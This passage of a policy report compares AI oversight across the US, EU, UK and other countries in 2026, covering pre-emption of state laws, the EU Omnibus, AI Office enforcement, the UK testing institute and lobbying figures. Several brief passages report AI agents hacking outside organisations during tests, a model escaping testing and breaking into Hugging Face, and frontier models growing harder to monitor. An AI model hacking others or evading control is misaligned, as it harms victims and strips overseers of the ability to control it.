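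The Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that turn photographs of people into nude images. In August, a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the law, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). In the autumn, the department merged its task force into a larger one that mainly coordinates cases against people who misuse AI. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The lawsuits can therefore continue, but the department no longer has a group that works only on challenging state laws.

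At the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether the Justice Department's lawsuits or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The executive order may have discouraged some states from passing laws, but it had not itself overridden any.

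### One national standard

The White House's framework for a national law, published on 20 March 2026, only makes recommendations. Under it, states could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). But they could not regulate how companies develop AI or punish developers when someone else uses their product illegally. The framework would rely on existing federal agencies instead of creating an AI regulator.

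Republican states could lose rules too. Texas, for instance, bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. A national law based on the framework could cancel parts of the Texas law and leave others in place, the law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

Supporters of a national standard argue that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Schruers cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He says such conflicts hurt small businesses most, and that some services may leave states where compliance is too hard.

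The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for ordinary AI products than for frontier models. New York's law now closely follows California's, and the heaviest duties in both fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. These companies can afford to file similar reports in two states. The patchwork could still grow if more states add audits with different standards.

The main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing", as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI and given no federal body the job. It would clearly have weakened oversight, judged by whether authorities lose the means to detect or stop harm. Many opponents of the moratorium want a federal law. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for comprehensive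 AI rules, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 partly answers this objection. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, the largest developers would need an outside audit every six months, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day and that CAISI would get $100 million a year. This might well be stronger oversight of catastrophic risks than the states provide.

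The draft would remove more state protections against other risks. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another that covers watermarks for AI-generated content. The ban on state rules and the new federal duties would both expire after three years, a period Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI", unless Congress renewed them. Until then, states could not respond to a new danger in how companies build models.

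The sponsors later split their draft into 11 bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers related to risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. By mid-September, the full House had not voted on any of the bills.

In November, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A federal minimum like this would remove most of the danger that pre-emption weakens oversight, but it would not give companies a single standard. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stronger, and companies would have a strong incentive to challenge those decisions in court.

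The Democrats will hold about 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one. New York's and Colorado's new laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

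## The European Union: delayed duties and new enforcement powers

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives 27 countries a single set of AI rules, which Congress has not done for the American states. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, and sets separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. In July 2026, the EU postponed and trimmed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Six days after the amendments took effect, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models.

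### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission first retreated in February 2025, when it announced that it would withdraw its September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let a person harmed by a high-risk AI system ask a court to make the company disclose evidence about the system. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm.

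The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the proposal was that it saw no prospect of an agreement. It announced the withdrawal on the day US Vice President JD Vance attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure had influenced the decision. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was guiding the proposal through the European Parliament, said that only big technology companies would benefit from the withdrawal.

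A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026 and has similar rules on evidence. But it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone rejected by hiring software because of her race.

### What the Omnibus postponed and cut

The Commission published its proposal for the Omnibus in November 2025 (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025), and Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The table compares the original Act with the changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

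| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | Commission must add equivalent duties to machinery law by August 2028 |
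| Safety components | Broader definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency and the like, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Register entry for systems whose makers consider them not high-risk | Includes a summary of the reasons and the countries of sale | Neither item required |
| Technical documentation | Simplified form for small companies | Also for somewhat larger ones |
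| Plan for monitoring a system after sale | Compulsory template | Voluntary template |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Take measures to support it |

The EU's Omnibus softened the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right to state that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

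The delay will also leave some systems exempt after the new deadlines pass. A company that sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later deadline extends it to hiring software and similar products first sold during the additional 16 months. Some of these products will lose the exemption because frequent updates will significantly change their design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

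A company may conclude that its system is not high-risk, even in a field such as hiring, because it does only a narrow or procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these companies to register, and the EU's data protection authorities objected. The compromise keeps registration but shortens the register entry. This is a small change, but it makes wrong self-assessments harder to detect. National authorities can still demand a company's full assessment, but they have less information for choosing which companies to ask.

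Moving machinery to its own law could be a real simplification, because manufacturers would otherwise have had to follow two overlapping sets of rules. This depends on the Commission writing equivalent requirements by August 2028. The Commission can also lift particular duties for other products, such as medical devices, where existing product law protects people equally well.

### New powers for the AI Office

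The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, access their models for testing, and require them to reduce risks. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

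Unlike New York's $3 million cap, the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, but it is based on the previous year's turnover and so lags behind a company that is growing fast. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the company could be fined at most about $138 million in 2026, equal to 15 hours of sales at its October run rate. In 2027, the limit will be almost $1 billion, even counting only revenue from the first nine months of 2026.

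The Omnibus kept these powers and added others. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI products built on their maker's own general-purpose model, as ChatGPT is, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

For the products it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. It can charge companies for the cost of enforcement if it finds a violation, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on those that refuse to cooperate. It must publish its decisions on violations and name the companies, whereas the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its findings.

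Putting one office in charge makes it harder for a company to seek out the most lenient of 27 countries, as American banks could seek out the most lenient supervisor. But a national authority that suspects one of these products violates the Act can now only ask the AI Office to intervene, and may wait four months to hear whether it will. If the AI Office is too busy, no other authority can enforce the Act in its place.

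From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers products designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if users can predictably produce such images with them and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

### Who does the work

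The AI Office had 145 staff in summer 2026, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press. Its AI safety team, which deals with the most advanced models, had 38 people, and its regulation and compliance team had 34. One expert told the same outlet that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It was still short of that target in mid-2026. It also had no head of AI safety or lead scientific adviser when the article was published, although it had attracted researchers from Google and UK AISI. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser,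 and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

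National authorities are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to name them. In July 2026, legislators were still citing missing authorities as one reason to postpone the high-risk duties, so governments that were slow to set up their authorities helped make the case for the delay. In August, the European Commission reminded governments in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on naming these bodies and funding them properly.

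### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Before August 2026, the AI Office could only hold what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their agents had hacked other organisations during tests, before either company announced it, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

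The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set dealt with security, outside evaluations and monitoring models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

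Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead, because under the Omnibus a company may decline a "simple" request about an AI product. Requests about general-purpose models have a separate legal basis. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that these requests would be mandatory from August.

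In October, Virkkunen announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had written to the two companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen described the letters' subjects in almost the same terms as the August letters had, so she may have meant those.

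*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office was therefore still gathering information almost four months after gaining its powers.

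It may lack the authority to go much further in this case. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

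A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to a court fight. The argument makes practical sense, since an attack harms its victim just as much if the model is not yet on sale. The Act's wording supports it less, because an accidental escape is not obviously a form of testing. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company were testing a model it already sold in Europe, because the exemption covers only the period before sale.

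### Checking what companies declare

Much of the Act relies on companies to report on themselves. A developer must tell the Commission when it is building one of the most advanced models, a category defined partly by the amount of computing used in training. The developer then assesses the model's dangers, decides how to reduce them and reports serious incidents. Like the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes, the AI Office may not learn of a worrying test result if the developer leaves it out of its reports.

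Anyone can see when a company has not published a summary of its training data, which may be why the AI Office could write to more than 30 companies so quickly. But officials cannot tell from a reported figure for computing use alone whether it is correct. They would need records from the data centre and someone who can interpret them. To check a claim that a model cannot help to make a biological weapon, they would need access to the model, experts in biology and enough time to repeat the developer's tests.

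Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organisations and several researchers asked the EU to build this capacity. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing a model from the market. Without any checks, a developer that honestly reports a danger may face more questions than one that hides it.

Occasional checks by the AI Office could deter false statements if companies cannot predict which statements it will examine and if the fines are large enough. The office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can appoint outside experts. But its safety team of 38 can repeat only a few demanding evaluations, and developers keep releasing new models.

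### Explanations for the retreat

The Commission's main defence of the Omnibus is that the high-risk duties were not ready to start. A company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Without standards, companies and the authorities checking them would each have had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant. Legislators maintained that the changes would not reduce protection.

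The unfinished standards are a good explanation for the delay. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, before legislators chose fixed dates. But unfinished standards do not explain why companies should give fewer details in a public register or take less responsibility for training their staff.

Those changes fit better with the Commission's second aim, competitiveness. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, describes the Commission's goal as reducing paperwork to help the EU compete in technology. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a September 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The French and German governments publicly asked for a one-year delay the day before the Commission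 proposed the Omnibus.

Industry was pressing for the same thing. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, the digital industry's annual declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. They also counted 146 meetings between technology companies and senior Commission staff in the first half of 2025. These figures come from the EU's lobbying register and published meeting records, but companies estimate their own spending, and the totals include lobbying on all kinds of digital law.

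In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That week, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Lobbying may have changed the Commission's position, although by then it was also clearer that the standards would not be ready.

The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. In November, the Financial Times reported that EU officials had discussed changes to the AI Act with his administration. But the rules for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American companies, took effect on time, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over those companies' products. The exemption for machinery went to European manufacturers.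 One would expect nearly the reverse if Washington had shaped the changes.

The US government could still influence how the Commission uses its powers. The Commission also negotiates tariffs with the United States and promotes European AI. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore hurt the EU in other negotiations, and officials might hold back even if no one asks them to.

In response to the Commission, civil society groups argue that a lighter burden for companies leaves people exposed during the delay. More than 100 of them called its wider digital package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That description overstates the AI changes, which include new bans and powers. But the groups have a point that the Commission could have postponed only the duties that needed standards. Companies could have registered their systems in August 2026 without any standard,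 and authorities would at least have known which systems were in use.

A change of leadership explains less of the shift in Brussels than in Washington. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the Omnibus, although the 2024 elections had by then moved the European Parliament to the right. The AI boom probably mattered, mainly because it was happening in America and European leaders were afraid of missing it.

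## The United Kingdom and other countries compared

People in Britain, Canada, South Korea and Japan use many of the same AI models as Americans, and their governments watched the same companies grow, but oversight did not weaken in all of them. Britain gave its testing institute more money and staff but never passed the AI law that its government had promised. South Korea brought a general AI law into force, while Canada let a bill lapse. The comparison is imperfect because the boom brought far more investment to the United States than to any other country, but it can rule out the theory that growth alone is enough to weaken oversight.

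### A narrower remit for the British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. In February 2025, the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* also quotes the government as saying that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

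The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, saw a pivot away from safety, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Hogarth seems mostly right about the most extreme risks. In its ministerial statement on the change (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government still warned that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

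The institute still works on that danger. In March 2026, a minister told Parliament that the institute was studying whether models could evade human control and supporting a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The main loss was work on bias. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can act against discriminatory software, but they do not test frontier models.

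The press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The institute's parent department was now seeking economic help from a company whose models the institute tested, although the institute was not given a dual mandate like the one CAISI received four months later.

### More money and staff

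The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost nine times CAISI's ordinary budget, or eight times if the pound is slightly weaker. Transformer gave a ratio of six, which is less useful because it counts CAISI's temporary loan.

DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department, reported that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026 and had tested over 30 advanced models. In October, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That would raise its yearly budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years, or about 45 percent over four. The announcement followed months of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which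 The Straits Times gives as the background to the spending (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

Even so, £66 million was only 0.11 percent of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. Like nearly every other oversight body, the British institute grew more slowly than the industry.

The same Treasury package included a separate biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute does not receive these credits, but a government that depends on such gifts may find it harder to publish criticism of the donors.

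### Access that Washington could interrupt

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The story relied on two unnamed sources, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute confirmed part of the story in a letter, writing that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

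On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan's warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

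The institute depends on voluntary agreements, so the interruption required no change in British law or policy. More money would not have prevented it. A legal duty to submit models before selling them in Britain might have helped, although an American developer under pressure from its own government could have withheld them from the British market.

### Closer to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and that the AI minister began attending Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models. The institute was nevertheless testing new models by October.

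The American centre was moving closer to the White House at about the same time, but the British one kept its freedom to publish. On 29 November, its directors sent Burnham a letter, which his office published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

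The letter is a weak test of the institute's independence because it supported Burnham's own campaign for an international agreement. A finding that embarrassed the government, or a company whose investment the government wanted, would be a better test.

### The missing AI bill

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. By March 2026, the science minister Patrick Vallance was telling Parliament that "there is no bill at the moment", according to Mondaq. Labour both made the promise and delayed the bill, so a change of government does not explain the delay. The missing bill counts as a failure to strengthen oversight rather than a weakening of existing oversight.

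In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's tests had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online platforms over illegal content, but usually only after people have seen it.

Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, also called it "a clear conflict of interest" for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to take a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Ten days later, Parliament's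 Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

Narayan replied in his October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals, and not to the company whose model caused it.

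### A regulator's new powers and new chair

On 1 January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gained powers to impose special rules on the largest technology companies. But three weeks later, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business.

That March, the authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It had reached similar decisions about Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic before the new chair arrived, so his appointment may not explain this one. In October 2025, it used its new powers to designate Google for special rules on search, including its AI-generated answers. Ministers were willing to remove a regulator's chair for the sake of growth, but there is little sign so far that this stopped the authority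 from acting.

The pressure extended beyond AI. In December 2024, the government had asked regulators across the economy for ideas to promote growth, and it later promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter.

### Canada, South Korea, Japan and China

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have imposed duties on companies behind "high-impact" systems. It died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was about to resign, suspended Parliament. His party's troubles had little to do with AI, so the timing is poor evidence of industry influence. However, Mark Carney's government could have revived the bill, and its AI minister said in 2025 that he did not want to put too much emphasis on regulation. Canada did keep the testing institute it had founded in November 2024.

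South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label some AI-generated content and manage the risks of systems used in fields such as health care and lending. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. The law still gave officials new powers, and it survived a change of government. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and a president from the rival party took office the following June.

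Japan's law of May 2025 mainly promotes AI. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the law contains no penalties. The law is still a small gain for oversight, since Japan previously had no general AI law.

China already required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. In September 2025, it also began requiring AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and labels hidden in the file. China has the second-largest AI industry, so its rules suggest that a big domestic industry does not always get the policy it wants. But the rules also serve censorship, and the regulators answer to the Communist Party, so giving them more power does not necessarily make the public safer.

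### From safety to action and impact

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea's summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. The shift away from safety began before Trump's election, although he may have strengthened it. Both the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

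The testing institutes also formed an international network in 2024. In December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the members' main joint work, comparing testing methods. The network never had power over companies, so it had little authority to lose.

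Burnham now wants to reverse the trend. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

### Which explanation fits

The table shows changes since January 2025. A dash means that there is too little evidence to judge.

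| Body or country | Mandate | Legal powers | Budget | Staff | Independence | Access to models | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI | Down, June 2025 | Unchanged (none) | Unchanged, fiscal 2024–26 | – | Down, 2026 | Up, by May 2026 | Down, June 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | Up, July 2026 | Up, August 2026 | – | Up, by mid-2026 | – | Up, August 2026 | Up, July 2026 |
| EU: high-risk rules | Unchanged | Down (delay), July 2026 | – | – | – | – | Down slightly, July 2026 |
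| UK: AI Security Institute | Down, February 2025 | Unchanged (none) | Up, October 2026 | Up, by March 2026 | – | Down, September 2026; at least partly restored, October | Unchanged, November 2026 |
| UK: competition authority | Down (growth), 2025 | Up, January 2025 | – | – | Down, January 2025 | – | – |
| Canada | Unchanged | Unchanged; bill lapsed, January 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | Up, January 2026 | Up, January 2026; fines deferred | – | – | – | – | – |
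| Japan | Up, 2025 | Up slightly, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| China | Up, September 2025 | Up, September 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |

A change of government explains much of what happened to CAISI but little of what happened in other countries. The British institute survived the Conservatives' defeat in 2024 and the arrival of a new prime minister in 2026, and China tightened its rules without a change of leadership.

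The contrast between the United States and Britain is consistent with an explanation based on the size of the domestic industry, since Britain's only major developer, Google's DeepMind, is American-owned. But industry size does not explain China's approach, or why Canada and Japan, with much smaller industries, also chose light rules or none. The Canadian and Japanese governments may have been influenced more by the companies they hoped to attract than by those they already had.

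Security concerns best explain the changes at the testing institutes. Britain's Labour government and the Republican administration in the United States narrowed their institutes' work to nearly the same list of threats within four months of each other, and both took frontier testing more seriously after the alarming models and incidents of 2026. But fear of attacks made the US government more secretive, while the British government continued to publish. Worries about growth are a better explanation than security for why governments delayed or dropped laws on ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring.

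This ranking is tentative because there are only seven jurisdictions, fewer than the eight possible combinations of three explanations that can each be present or absent. The cases also influence one another. The White House apparently interrupted British testing, and British ministers reportedly delayed their bill with Washington in mind. The comparison does show that a boom alone does not weaken every oversight body. It cannot rule out that the boom had an effect, because growth may have pushed every government towards lighter oversight while fear of attacks pushed some harder the other way.

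## How AI companies seek influence: lobbying filings, election spending and interviews

If the AI boom pushes governments towards lighter oversight, some of that pressure probably comes from AI companies. American law requires these companies to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, and it requires super PACs to disclose what they spend on elections. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Researchers have also interviewed policy experts and analysed the comments that companies send to regulators.

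To attribute a decision to a company's influence, researchers need to know what the company asked for and whether the request reached the decision-maker. They also need some reason to think the decision-maker would otherwise have decided differently. Almost all the evidence on AI companies lacks at least one of these three things.

### What a lobbying filing contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who contact federal officials more than once for a paying client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally phones the president therefore usually does not have to register. Every quarter, a registered lobbyist's firm or employer reports the topics, the agencies or chambers of Congress contacted, and the amount of money involved. It does not have to name the officials or say what it wanted from them.

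The topics listed in lobbying filings can mislead, because companies on opposite sides list the same ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic has publicly supported strict limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has campaigned against them. OpenAI lobbied on ways to oversee AI safety and has asked policymakers to give CAISI more resources, so at least some of the money supports more oversight. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a declared sum does not show that a company got what it wanted.

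### Counting AI lobbyists

The best-known count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter rules. For its report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying filings for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They found that 3,570 people had lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022.

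This number is a better measure of how widely AI concerns American business than of the AI industry's power. It includes anyone whose filings mentioned AI even once in a year. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, and Intuit, which sells tax software, had more than Amazon. The number also includes opponents of the AI developers, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels. The association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. The search missed some relevant lobbying, for instance by data centre companies that wrote only "energy infrastructure" on the form.

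By Public Citizen's newer method, the number of people lobbying on AI grew by 62 percent between 2023 and 2025, from 2,210 to 3,570. Pairings of a lobbyist with a client grew by 72 percent, to 6,110. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), an earlier Public Citizen report, gave a total of 3,410 lobbyists for 2023, but it counted pairings, so a person with five clients counted five times. Comparing that total with the 3,570 people in 2025 would wrongly put growth at 5 percent. The earlier report found 2,136 people, and its search did not include data centres.

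OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that 774 organisations lobbied on AI in 2025 and that over 3,500 lobbying reports mentioned it, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*. The number of reports is close to Public Citizen's count of 3,570 lobbyists only by coincidence, because one organisation can account for several reports a year. Public Citizen counted more organisations (1,024), probably because it also searched for data centres and self-driving vehicles.

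Both analyses found that companies had far more resources than their critics. Corporations and trade groups accounted for 82 percent of Public Citizen's pairings in 2025. Microsoft spent $10.1 million on all its federal lobbying that year, while the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on biased algorithms among many other subjects, spent $1.8 million.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but their figures do not establish this. Congress also passed no general AI safety law between 2020 and 2022, when there were little more than a third as many AI lobbyists. Legislators became much more interested in AI after that, so lobbyists may have stopped laws that would otherwise have passed, but showing this would require the history of particular bills.

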